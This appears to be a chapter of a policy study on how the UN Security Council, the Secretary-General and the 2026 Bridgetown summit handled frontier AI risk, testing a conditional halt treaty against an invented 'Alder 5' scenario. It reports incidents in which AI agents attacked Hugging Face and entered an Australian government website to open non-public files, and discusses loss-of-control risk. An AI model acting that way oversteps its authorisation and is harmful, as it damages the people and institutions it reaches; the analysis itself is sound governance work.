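### What the Council can order

The Security Council has fifteen members. Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States are permanent, and the General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. A decision on a matter of substance needs nine votes and fails if a permanent member votes against it. If the Council finds a threat to international peace, it can impose sanctions or authorise military force.

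The veto does not apply to procedural decisions, such as what to put on the agenda and whom to invite. A permanent member can therefore stop the Council from giving orders about AI, but it cannot prevent a meeting that nine members want.

The threat need not be military, and in 2014 the Council declared the Ebola outbreak in Africa a threat to international peace and security. France, which convened the 2026 meeting, made a more traditional argument. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), France said that AI was making it easier to obtain expertise in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry that has both peaceful and harmful uses. A European diplomat quoted in The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN* was more worried that "algorithms interacting with each other" might one day start a war.

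The Council held its first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, according to the United Nations' *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence*. It discussed AI again in 2024 and 2025, but the Center on International Cooperation describes the 2026 meeting as the first to focus on safety risks from increasingly capable systems, including loss of control.

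The Council can meet at short notice, but that made little difference in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and the Council did not discuss the danger until late September, when France held the monthly presidency and foreign ministers were already in New York. On the day of the meeting, the Australian prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government website in June and opened non-public files, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. Nobody had reported that incident to the Council, so it could not have responded earlier.

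### What the briefers asked for

Yoshua Bengio, the co-chair of the UN's Scientific Panel, was due to speak first. According to the Egyptian news site Elbalad, he called the dangers "real and imminent" and said that AI agents had recently done things that would be crimes if people had done them. He also said that the race to build stronger systems was a choice made by companies, not a law of nature.

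Bengio asked for a common definition of an AI incident, a shared way of reporting incidents, and international agreements to promote technical methods that make AI safe by design, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). The definition would be useful immediately, because the United States and China announced their incident channel two days later without defining an incident.

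Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, reports that Bengio also called for licensing of frontier AI. Under licensing, a developer normally needs permission before it goes ahead. Alder would have to show that its model was safe enough, and an unconvinced regulator could refuse permission. The Observatory's treaty leaves that case open. Bengio's request was also more prescriptive than the Panel's reports are allowed to be. That limit doesn't apply to speeches by a co-chair such as Bengio, but a government that distrusts the Panel could use this speech against it.

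Sam Altman of OpenAI said companies should not build systems unless they can provide strong evidence that people can align and monitor them and keep them safe. This also puts the burden of proof on the developer, though he apparently did not say who would judge the evidence. He asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks, fast and accurate incident reporting, and secure channels for sharing information about threats. According to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat, he also told the Council that OpenAI had already voluntarily slowed its development because of safety concerns.

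Altman wanted governments "accountable to the people they serve" to shape the most important decisions. China might reasonably hear that as an attempt to exclude it. But he also said that competing countries that "don't always like each other very much" had cooperated over powerful technologies before and should do so again, as Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reports.

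Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who spoke by video, made the most specific proposals. He called for narrow agreements that every country could support, starting with a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted common standards for testing models, better systems for evaluation and verification, and international reporting of serious safety incidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). He said Anthropic would slow down as much as necessary, but that the risks were too big for one company to manage.

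His first proposal is a red line that governments can easily accept, because the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already prohibits them from developing biological weapons by any means. The convention is a less encouraging model for verification because it has no inspectors, and negotiations to add compliance checks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft.

Clément Delangue of Hugging Face described the attack on his company and how the company had used AI to defend itself. It had relied on a Chinese model because comparable American tools had more restrictions. He wanted more transparency across the industry. He thought powerful AI was less dangerous than its unequal distribution between attackers and defenders, large companies and everyone else, and strong and weak countries.

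His experience is a good argument against restrictions that stop defenders from using existing models, but a weaker one against a conditional halt, which would leave those models available and stop the training of more capable ones. A government that shared his view would still worry that an attacker outside the treaty might get a better model than its own defenders had.

Press accounts do not report any of the four proposing a capability threshold or an international pause. Amodei came closest to proposing a verification body. He wanted systems that would let states assess frontier models for themselves, but the accounts mention no institution to run them. Altman's standards would help governments test whether a model had crossed a threshold, once they had chosen one.

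### Criticism of the guest list

A former chief of staff at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, complained in IPS Journal that the executives warning about the race were the same people running it. She pointed out that Bengio was the only briefer from outside the industry. Apart from member states' representatives, no women spoke, nor did anyone from civil society or the Global South, although France could have invited the Panel's other co-chair, Maria Ressa.

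Chinese developers were apparently missing as well, so the Council seems to have heard from companies that an American halt would affect but not from their Chinese competitors. *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting* (Zhang, 2026) cited a Reuters report that two Chinese developers would brief the Council. But a French official quoted in *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday* (The Brussels Times, 2026) listed only Bengio and the three Western executives, and accounts of the meeting mention no others.

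The criticism is a fair description of the briefing. But the executives do not seem to have weakened it on the points that matter to a conditional treaty, because they asked for more international oversight than several of the governments did. Their influence would be a bigger problem at the next stage. If the Council had to decide whether a model had crossed a threshold and its only witnesses worked for the developers, it would have no independent account to compare with theirs.

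### What the members would accept

France went furthest. Its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, said that AI's capabilities must develop in step with people's ability to understand, evaluate and control the risks, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. He urged states to write common rules within the UN, strengthen safeguards and oversight, and create a global mechanism for governing AI. He compared the moment with the start of the atomic age. Taken literally, his first point would set a condition on AI development, which would have to slow down whenever understanding fell behind. But he did not say how to measure AI's capabilities or people's ability to understand, evaluate and control the risks.

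Britain also supported regulation. Ed Miliband, the foreign secretary, said technology leaders were right that preventing a catastrophe could not be left to them alone. He called for companies to be more transparent and said people would get AI's full benefits only once it was regulated. Press accounts do not mention him asking for a UN institution. He pointed instead to Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

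Fu Cong, China's ambassador, supported better regulatory frameworks, emergency response and cross-border cooperation. He said that technology giants should "subject themselves to regulation by law and oversight by the public", according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. China would therefore accept rules for companies and some joint response to emergencies, but Fu did not tie either to a capability threshold.

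Russia would accept less. Its deputy ambassador agreed that people must control AI, but said each state should decide on the controls at national level. He wanted any international dialogue to be inclusive, intergovernmental and based on consensus. Requiring consensus would give every participant a veto, not just the Council's five permanent members. Russia does not always insist on consensus, as the divided vote on its own AI resolution showed two months later.

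The United States would accept only an exchange of good practice. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that the rapid advance of AI was not "a reason to pause its further development". He warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He thought governments should build expertise at home, because "you cannot govern technology you do not understand".

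That last argument has some merit, since the UN's own Panel had found that most countries could not assess frontier models. But the finding supports shared testing as much as it supports leaving each country to itself. Even with expertise at home, a small state can learn very little about an American model it can't examine.

Fu's reply was mostly about access. He accused "certain major Powers" of trying to keep their technological edge through monopoly in a "quest for digital hegemony", and warned that rival groups of countries would end up with incompatible standards. He and Kratsios disagreed about who should have the technology and who should write the rules, but neither is on record arguing about when a developer should have to stop.

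Among the elected members, the Democratic Republic of the Congo was concerned with who writes the standards. Its foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, said developing countries could not be "mere users" of technologies designed elsewhere, or receive standards they had not adequately helped to shape, according to The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026). She gave a reason to reject a threshold chosen by a few rich countries, though she was not opposing a threshold itself.

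Three other elected members, Bahrain, Denmark and Latvia, had signed the Finnish–Norwegian call two days earlier. If France and Britain joined them, a resolution supporting the institution the call proposes would start with five of the nine votes it needed, though Denmark's term ends in December 2026.

The meeting produced neither an international agreement nor a common limit on the pace of development, according to the Polish broadcaster RMF24's *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ*. This is weak evidence of how members would have voted on an agreement, since countries hold briefings to hear evidence and no account mentions a draft. But even a non-binding text might have been difficult to agree on. Earlier that month, the Council was due to issue its first statement on terrorism in five years after reportedly tense talks, partly over its wording on new technology, according to Global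 Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). Such statements need the agreement of all 15 members.

Latvia brought the subject of technology back to the Council on 24 November with an open debate on resolving conflicts. India, which is not a Council member, asked for AI to be used in ways that keep people central and respect sovereignty, according to ETV Bharat's *At UNSC Meet, India Flags Risks Of AI Misuse In Conflicts* (2026). India's ambassador called the risks of AI real, but the reported parts of his speech are mainly about war and terrorism.

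### Could the Council act on a threshold?

Suppose that, in the invented case, Alder 5 completes its 27 projects and China asks the Council to meet. The United States could object, but nine votes would be enough to put the model on the agenda. The Council could then invite Alder, the American institute and the Scientific Panel to explain the result. It can therefore already hold the kind of meeting that the Finnish–Norwegian call proposes a new institution should convene, but there is no agreed threshold and nobody to test for it.

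Ordering Alder to stop would be much harder. Nine members would first have to agree that a test result threatened international peace, even though it had not yet harmed anyone. The United States could then veto the order. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from votes on settling it peacefully, but not from votes on enforcement.

If the US government wants Alder to stop, it can use American law and would hardly need the Council. An international order to stop matters most when the developer's own government refuses to act, and for the leading companies, that government has a veto. The Stimson Center's *AI on the agenda* notes that the permanent membership still reflects the world of 1945, but that membership also protects both of the countries that now lead in AI.

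The Council could more easily stop a developer in Canada or Japan, which have no veto. Governments without a veto would then be accepting a rule that the most advanced AI companies could escape, and Wagner's objection would be hard to answer.

According to IPS Journal, many members also said that the Council should not impinge on UN agencies already dealing with AI. This concern is reasonable for jobs, education or access to computing power. It is less convincing for military AI, which is within the Council's remit but outside that of the Global Dialogue and the Scientific Panel. For civilian models, scientists or national institutes could do the tests, and the Council could deal with states that ignored the results.

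### Ways around the veto

The Council could act before anyone knows whose company will be affected. It did something similar in 2004, when resolution 1540 required every state to pass laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state actors. A resolution on AI could require all states to report large training runs, or to have the power to stop them. Some governments objected in 2004 that fifteen states were writing law for everyone else. They would probably object again, and any permanent member could still veto a later order it did not want to obey.

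The Council has also once reversed the effect of the veto, so that it helped to enforce an agreement. Resolution 2231, adopted in 2015, lifted UN sanctions on Iran as part of a nuclear agreement. If a party to that agreement complained of serious non-compliance, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany complained in August 2025 and the sanctions returned a month later, although Iran, Russia and China disputed that this was legally valid.

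An AI resolution could copy this procedure. The Council would agree in advance on a capability threshold and a halt. If a named body reported that Alder 5 had crossed the threshold, the halt would begin 30 days later unless the Council voted to cancel it, and China could veto the cancellation. The United States would need to accept this only once, while the danger still looked distant. Barten's treaty relies on the same reasoning.

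Iran, however, had no veto in 2015, and it agreed to the arrangement to escape sanctions. The United States and China would have to impose a similar one on themselves. The 2025 dispute also suggests that a government facing a halt would challenge the validity of the report that triggered the halt.

The critic in IPS Journal would avoid the veto by creating a separate institution, and thinks the Council should have considered the Finnish–Norwegian proposal for one. She cites the OECD's convention against bribery as a model for the institution's technical work. Members of the convention approve assessments of each country by "consensus minus one", so no country can block the findings about itself. If an AI institution used this rule, the United States could not by itself stop a report on Alder, but it could with the support of one ally. The rule covers only the approval of reports, and governments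 would still have to agree on a duty to halt training.

Either route can stop American training only with American consent. Tony Oweke helped to secure the creation of the UN's Panel and Dialogue as an adviser to Kenya's mission. He says in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that any UN role beyond holding discussions depends on convincing the US government and its allies, which he calls "an extremely uphill task". Two days after the article appeared, Kratsios told the Council that even the discussions must not go too far.

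## The Secretary-General, from an AI agency to a risk management framework

UN Secretary-General António Guterres has proposed weaker AI institutions as his warnings about AI have grown more severe. In June 2023 he favoured an AI agency modelled on the IAEA, which inspects nuclear sites. By September 2026 he counted runaway AI among three existential threats. Two months later, at a summit in Barbados, he asked states for a "risk management framework" that his envoy described as neither a treaty nor regulation. None of his reported proposals includes a capability threshold or a duty to halt training.

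A Secretary-General can't commit any government, so his views are poor evidence of what states would accept. His views still matter because some of his projects have become institutions. The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue both began as recommendations from a group he convened.

### An agency like the IAEA

Guterres told reporters on 12 June 2023 that he was favourable to an AI agency inspired by the IAEA. He said the alarm over AI was loudest among the people who had designed it (The New Arab, *UN chief Guterres backs idea of global AI watchdog like nuclear agency*). He called the IAEA model "very interesting" but said "only member states can create it".

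Three weeks earlier, Sam Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI had suggested an authority like the IAEA to inspect any AI project above a certain level of capability or computation. Guterres made the same comparison but did not propose a threshold. Such an agency would have settled who decides that a trigger has occurred, but he did not specify what its inspectors would look for or what would happen if they found it.

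In July 2023 the Secretary-General told the Security Council that he welcomed calls for a new UN body on AI. He named three possible models: the IAEA, which carries out inspections; the civil aviation agency, which sets standards; and the IPCC, which reviews research. When states created the Scientific Panel two years later, they chose something close to the IPCC, the least demanding of the three for them.

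### The Advisory Body's undefined condition

At the June press conference, Guterres also announced that he would set up an advisory body to prepare possible initiatives, according to China Daily's *UN chief supports creation of AI watchdog body* (2023). He could do this without a vote. The High-level Advisory Body on AI had 39 members from 33 countries and a 12-month term starting on 26 October 2023, according to the United Nations.

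*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, found a "global governance deficit". It illustrated this with seven AI initiatives from outside the UN, including the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul ministerial statement. Seven rich countries had joined all of them, and 118 had joined none.

The members made seven recommendations:

1. an international scientific panel
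2. a policy dialogue on AI governance
3. an exchange for AI standards, with a register of definitions and ways to evaluate systems
4. a network to build skills and capacity
5. a global fund for AI
6. a global framework for AI data
7. an AI office in the UN Secretariat

States adopted the first two in August 2025, but in a weaker form. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI wanted the dialogue to meet twice a year, but governments settled on once. It also wanted them to use the meetings to share, voluntarily, any AI incident that "stretched or exceeded the capacity of State agencies to respond". The seven themes that states later chose for the Dialogue do not mention incidents. If incidents had been a theme, the delegates in Geneva in July 2026 could have asked Australia about the agent that had got into its government website a month earlier, provided Australia knew about it by then.

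The seven recommendations do not include an AI agency, which the members considered but decided not to recommend for the time being. But they thought that if the risks became more serious and more concentrated, states might have to consider a stronger institution with powers to monitor, verify and enforce.

This proposal is conditional, since it calls for a response if the danger grows, but it does badly on the four questions. The members gave no measure of "serious" or "concentrated", so nobody can tell when the condition has been met. They appointed no one to decide, and their own body ceased to exist soon afterwards. Even if everyone agreed that the risks had grown, states would only be expected to consider an institution, and the report is advisory, so it does not bind them to do that.

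The events of 2026 show why the missing definition matters. After the Hugging Face attack, the Scientific Panel announced that the main conditions for losing control had occurred together. The 2024 report would not settle the argument if one government said that the risks were now clearly more serious and talks on an agency should begin, and another answered that people had stopped the agents and the damage was limited.

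The Advisory Body also reverses the order of a conditional treaty, because it would create the institution only after the danger had grown. Barten wants the institutions and rules in place first, so that only the halt depends on the trigger. Institutions take time to build. The IAEA began work in 1957, almost four years after President Eisenhower proposed an atomic energy agency in December 1953. If AI's abilities double within months, as the Panel reported for certain software tasks, a delay that long would probably defeat the purpose.

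The Advisory Body's decision not to recommend an agency can reasonably be defended. In 2024 an agency would have had no agreed tests to apply, and governments were unlikely to give it access to their companies. States could accept a panel and a dialogue, and did so without a vote. At least in public, Guterres accepted the plan without the agency he had favoured fifteen months before. According to the United Nations, he said that he fully supported the recommendations and called them a blueprint.

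### "Responsible pacing"

Guterres's language became much stronger in September 2026. On 16 September he named runaway AI, the climate crisis and deepening inequalities as "three existential threats" (Global Issues, *AI, climate and conflicts top Guterres’s agenda ahead of General Assembly*, 2026). Six days later, in his last address to the General Assembly as Secretary-General, he asked leaders to "advance the conditions for the responsible pacing of AI" and to work towards a multilateral risk management framework with "credible and independent oversight" (Slodkowski, *UN chief urges AI curbs in farewell assembly speech*, 2026).

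"Pacing" was a new word in this debate. Ten days before the speech, Dario Amodei had called on developers to "pace the frontier", which Stokel-Walker summarized as slowing down until safety work and independent oversight could catch up. Guterres may have borrowed the term. His version is more cautious, because he asked leaders to advance the *conditions* for pacing. A government could claim to be doing that by funding research on evaluation while its companies trained new models as fast as before.

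Guterres was more definite about the countries that lead in AI. He said they "must share information on emerging safety risks", cooperate on testing and work towards common safeguards. ITWeb's *UN chief warns about ‘killer robots’ amid AI debate* reports that he compared the task to managing nuclear weapons in the Cold War, when rivals set up ways to reduce misunderstandings and control escalation. Those arrangements included hotlines, which the United States and China were about to imitate with their incident channel. They also included treaties that limited the number of missiles, but Guterres did not ask for an equivalent for AI.

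The next day he warned that the world could not afford "a race to the bottom on AI safety", according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *UN chief urges global AI cooperation* (2026).

Guterres came closest to stating a rule two months later in Barbados. Asked what people should remember from the summit, he replied that the evolution of AI models "cannot go faster than the capacity to control their safety". Taken literally, this is a condition for continuing to develop AI, and it would already have been breached. In his opening speech the same day, he had cited the Scientific Panel's finding that "AI guardrails are trailing capabilities", as quoted in Radio Generation's *UN chief warns AI development is outpacing safety regulations*. Together, the two statements imply that developers should be slowing down now.

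The Secretary-General did not draw that conclusion. He told reporters that the aim was not to stop innovation or spread fear, and he proposed speeding up governance. One practical advantage of this approach is that governments can hire testers without anyone's permission. But if governance does not catch up, his rule requires holding the models back, and he proposed no way to enforce that.

### The Bridgetown summit

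The UN and Barbados held the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety on 23 November 2026. Before the summit, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's special envoy for digital technologies, said that 135 leaders had raised concerns about AI at the General Assembly that autumn, compared with three in 2017 (Global Issues, *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond*, 2026). He wanted the summit to build on that momentum and on the Finnish–Norwegian call, which Guterres had endorsed in September.

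The UN expected about 150 people, in person and online. More than 250 took part, from governments, technology companies, AI safety institutes, universities and civil society, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. Expected guests included ministers from Norway and Finland, members of the Scientific Panel, an American "senior diplomat" and Chinese experts. The United States had either stayed away from the Geneva Dialogue or played only a minor part in it, so even a diplomat's attendance would have been a small advance, but accounts of the day do not confirm who came.

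The organisers of the Bridgetown meeting excluded military AI, as the Dialogue and WAICO do. They planned no negotiated outcome, so the meeting produced a request from its hosts and participants.

Much of the summit was about countries that buy AI instead of building it. Gill said that rich countries had 500 digital incident response teams and low-income countries had six. The day before, the Scientific Panel had published a second thematic brief, on building capacity, which highlighted the value of testing AI systems in a country's own languages. These systems perform worse, and can be less safe, in many African languages and Caribbean creoles, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

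Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, made the most concrete demands. An interviewer asked her whether an AI laboratory should pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank, and whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off the laboratory's models in an emergency. She said yes to both, adding that the buyer's ability to say "no more" had to be "a condition of the sale".

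Her kill switch has a trigger (an emergency), a party to judge it (the Barbadian government) and a consequence, which is more than most of the official texts contain. A small state could write it into a contract without waiting for a treaty. But it protects Barbados only as a customer. If agents running on Alder 5 broke into a bank from servers in Texas, Barbados could cancel its own subscription, but the intrusion would continue. The switch also would not stop Alder from training its next model.

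Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, represented industry by video. He agreed that AI was in some ways "moving faster than the speed of safety", but also wanted it to spread more quickly, particularly in the global South. These positions are compatible if companies spread existing models and hold back on more capable ones, but Smith is not reported to have proposed holding anything back.

The Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the global South, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Participants also proposed regional pools of graphics processors to give every country a basic amount of computing power. Mottley said they had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control,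 presumably the Finnish–Norwegian one. Only that last request concerns the danger a conditional treaty is meant to address, and it refers to another text for the details. The full wording of the Call to Action is unconfirmed, so the document may contain more on safety than press accounts suggest.

### The framework and its deadline

Accounts differ on what Guterres asked states to do. The UN's news service, in the article that allAfrica republished, quotes him calling on them to "begin discussions" on a multilateral AI risk management framework. Xinhua reports that he urged them to develop one within a year. Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*, citing the French agency AFP, gives the fullest version, in which states would coordinate their efforts and draw up a framework over the following year. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight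 of AI risks* gives the deadline as "by next year".

He spoke several times that day and may well have said both things. A single meeting would satisfy the first request, but only a finished text would satisfy the second.

A year would be fast. Negotiators spent about eight months on the rules for the Panel and the Dialogue, which only study and discuss AI. The ministers at Seoul gave themselves nine months to propose risk thresholds and published none. But 2027 offers unusually good opportunities to discuss a draft framework. The second Dialogue meets in May, the General Assembly begins its review of the Global Digital Compact in September, and Britain wants its G20 compact in November.

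According to allAfrica, Guterres listed six elements in his remarks to reporters:

- safety measures that all countries would share
- similar methods of testing
- clear standards and safeguards
- a minimum level of transparency
- independent evaluators and overseers for the most advanced models
- help for every country in applying the other five

He also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses. According to the Emirati news agency WAM (2026), he had asked in his opening speech for comparable assessments and common terminology but rejected a single model for all countries. It is unconfirmed whether a concept paper develops any of this.

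On this evidence, the framework has no trigger. Testing and oversight would apply to advanced models all the time, and a bad result would have no agreed consequence. The third item, on safeguards and standards, could include a capability threshold if states want one.

"Independent evaluation and oversight" implies a body that neither the developer nor its government controls. Guterres has asked for such a body in nearly the same words since September, but he has not said which one should decide. The Scientific Panel is independent but cannot enter laboratories. National institutes sometimes can, but they answer to governments.

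Gill answered the remaining two questions before the summit began. "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation," he said, describing the framework as something countries could use to build national AI safety infrastructure. States would choose what to adopt, and none of it would be binding. In the Alder case, evaluators might confirm under common rules that Alder 5 had completed 27 of the 50 projects. The United States could then order a halt, ask for a firewall or do nothing, and any of these would be consistent with the framework.

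The framework Gill described could still be useful for a conditional agreement. In January 2023 the US government's standards agency, NIST, published a voluntary document with almost the same name, the AI Risk Management Framework. It advises organisations to safely stop developing and deploying a system that presents unacceptable risks, such as catastrophic ones, until they can manage those risks. So a text with no legal force can include a conditional halt. NIST left each organisation to decide how much risk to tolerate, and the companies' commitments at Seoul have the same gap. States could fill that gap in a UN framework by agreeing on the level.

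Oversight can also give a voluntary text some force. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 created in 1989, issues recommendations against money laundering that are not part of a treaty. Governments evaluate one another's compliance, and the body publishes lists of countries with serious failings, whose banks then find it harder to do business abroad. In 2016 its evaluators criticised the United States for letting people hide who owned companies, and Congress passed a law on this in 2021. But the American government exempted domestic companies from the law in 2025. Peer pressure influenced even the most powerful member for a while, but a process that takes years is better suited to financial crime than to an AI system that has just crossed a threshold.

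Guterres has not proposed any penalty of this kind. If states keep both the independent overseer and the adaptable framework he requested, they will have to explain what the overseer does when a country declines to follow the framework.

### What he can do without the member states

A Secretary-General can convene experts, appoint envoys, co-host a summit with a willing government and make proposals on almost any subject. Guterres did all of these for AI. He also picked the candidates for the Scientific Panel, but the General Assembly had to appoint them.

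His strongest formal power comes from Article 99 of the UN Charter, which lets him bring to the Security Council any matter he thinks may threaten international peace and security. He used it in December 2023 over the war in Gaza. Two days later the United States vetoed a resolution demanding a ceasefire. He could use it if Alder 5 crossed a threshold, and would not need China or anyone else to ask for the meeting. He could not make the Council act, and he would depend on others to tell him about the test.

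Any measure with legal force needs governments, because only they can found an agency, accept inspectors, fund either, or promise to halt training. Smaller proposals also depend on them. Guterres has proposed a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building, but it needs contributors. The UN-backed network for building AI skills has advanced further and has 27 centres in five regions, according to WAM, perhaps because it involves cooperation on something most governments want.

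The framework could move from one category to the other fairly easily. Tony Oweke pointed out to Stokel-Walker that any state may table a resolution in the General Assembly at any time, and that the United States and China had each done so on AI. Barbados could submit a resolution that opened negotiations on the framework and set the deadline.

Small island states have succeeded with this method before. In March 2023 Vanuatu persuaded the Assembly to ask the International Court of Justice for an opinion on states' duties over climate change, and the resolution passed without a vote. A resolution on AI might be harder to pass, because the day after the Bridgetown summit a committee of the Assembly split over Russia's text supporting two existing bodies.

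### The succession

Guterres leaves office on 31 December 2026, about eleven months before his deadline for the framework. According to Mediafax, he said in Barbados that he would advise his successor to pay particular attention to controlling AI. As of 4 December, he had no successor.

Governments nominate the candidates, as the United Nations' *Selection and Appointment of the Next Secretary-General* explains. The Security Council then recommends one of them to the General Assembly, with at least nine votes and no veto. The field had grown from seven in September (Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Will Be the Next UN Secretary-General?*) to eight by December. The Council's tenth straw poll, on 30 November, produced no winner. Business Standard's *UN still hasn't agreed on next secretary-general as Dec 31 deadline nears*, an Associated Press report, gives these results for the leading candidates:

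| Candidate | For | Against | Permanent members among those against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebeca Grynspan (Costa Rica) | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| Lana Nusseibeh (United Arab Emirates) | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Carolyn Rodrigues Birkett (Guyana) | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Rafael Grossi (Argentina) | 7 | 8 | 3 |

Grynspan, who runs the UN's trade body, had received 12 votes on 5 November and 10 on 20 November. Nusseibeh entered the race late, and three permanent members had opposed her on 20 November. She gained the most between the last two polls, but was still one vote short and faced one potential veto.

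*What happens if the UN cannot agree on Antonio Guterres's successor?* (Massoud, 2026) notes that the UN Charter does not specify what happens if the Council can't agree. Fakti.bg's *The UN Still Has No Successor to Guterres* gives options including temporarily extending Guterres's term or appointing an acting head. Both have precedents. In 1950 the General Assembly gave Trygve Lie three more years after the Soviet Union blocked a second term, and in 1961 it made U Thant acting secretary-general after Dag Hammarskjöld's death. A former UN official quoted by Fakti.bg expected the Council and the Assembly to keep working during a vacancy, but foresaw difficulties with key appointments and the budget. These difficulties could affect a new framework, which would need staff and money.

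The candidates' positions on an AI agency or the Bridgetown framework are unconfirmed, and their backgrounds offer only hints. Grossi heads the IAEA, the organisation Guterres wanted to imitate, so he would know well what inspections require. Nusseibeh's government signed the Finnish–Norwegian call.

Michelle Bachelet, the former president of Chile, has the clearest record. She was among the candidates at a UN town hall in July but not among the leaders in the November polls. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) recalls that in 2021, as the UN's human rights chief, she led work on a report that urged states to ban AI applications that cannot comply with human rights law. The report also recommended moratoriums on the sale and use of high-risk systems until adequate safeguards existed. Like Miotti's ban, these moratoriums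 would begin at once and end once a condition was met, but they concerned surveillance and privacy more than loss of control.

The next Secretary-General could drop the framework without consulting anyone, because its only basis is Guterres's request. The Panel and the Dialogue are safer because a General Assembly resolution created them. The selection process also discourages candidates from making bold AI proposals, such as putting inspectors in American and Chinese laboratories, since either government could veto their appointment.
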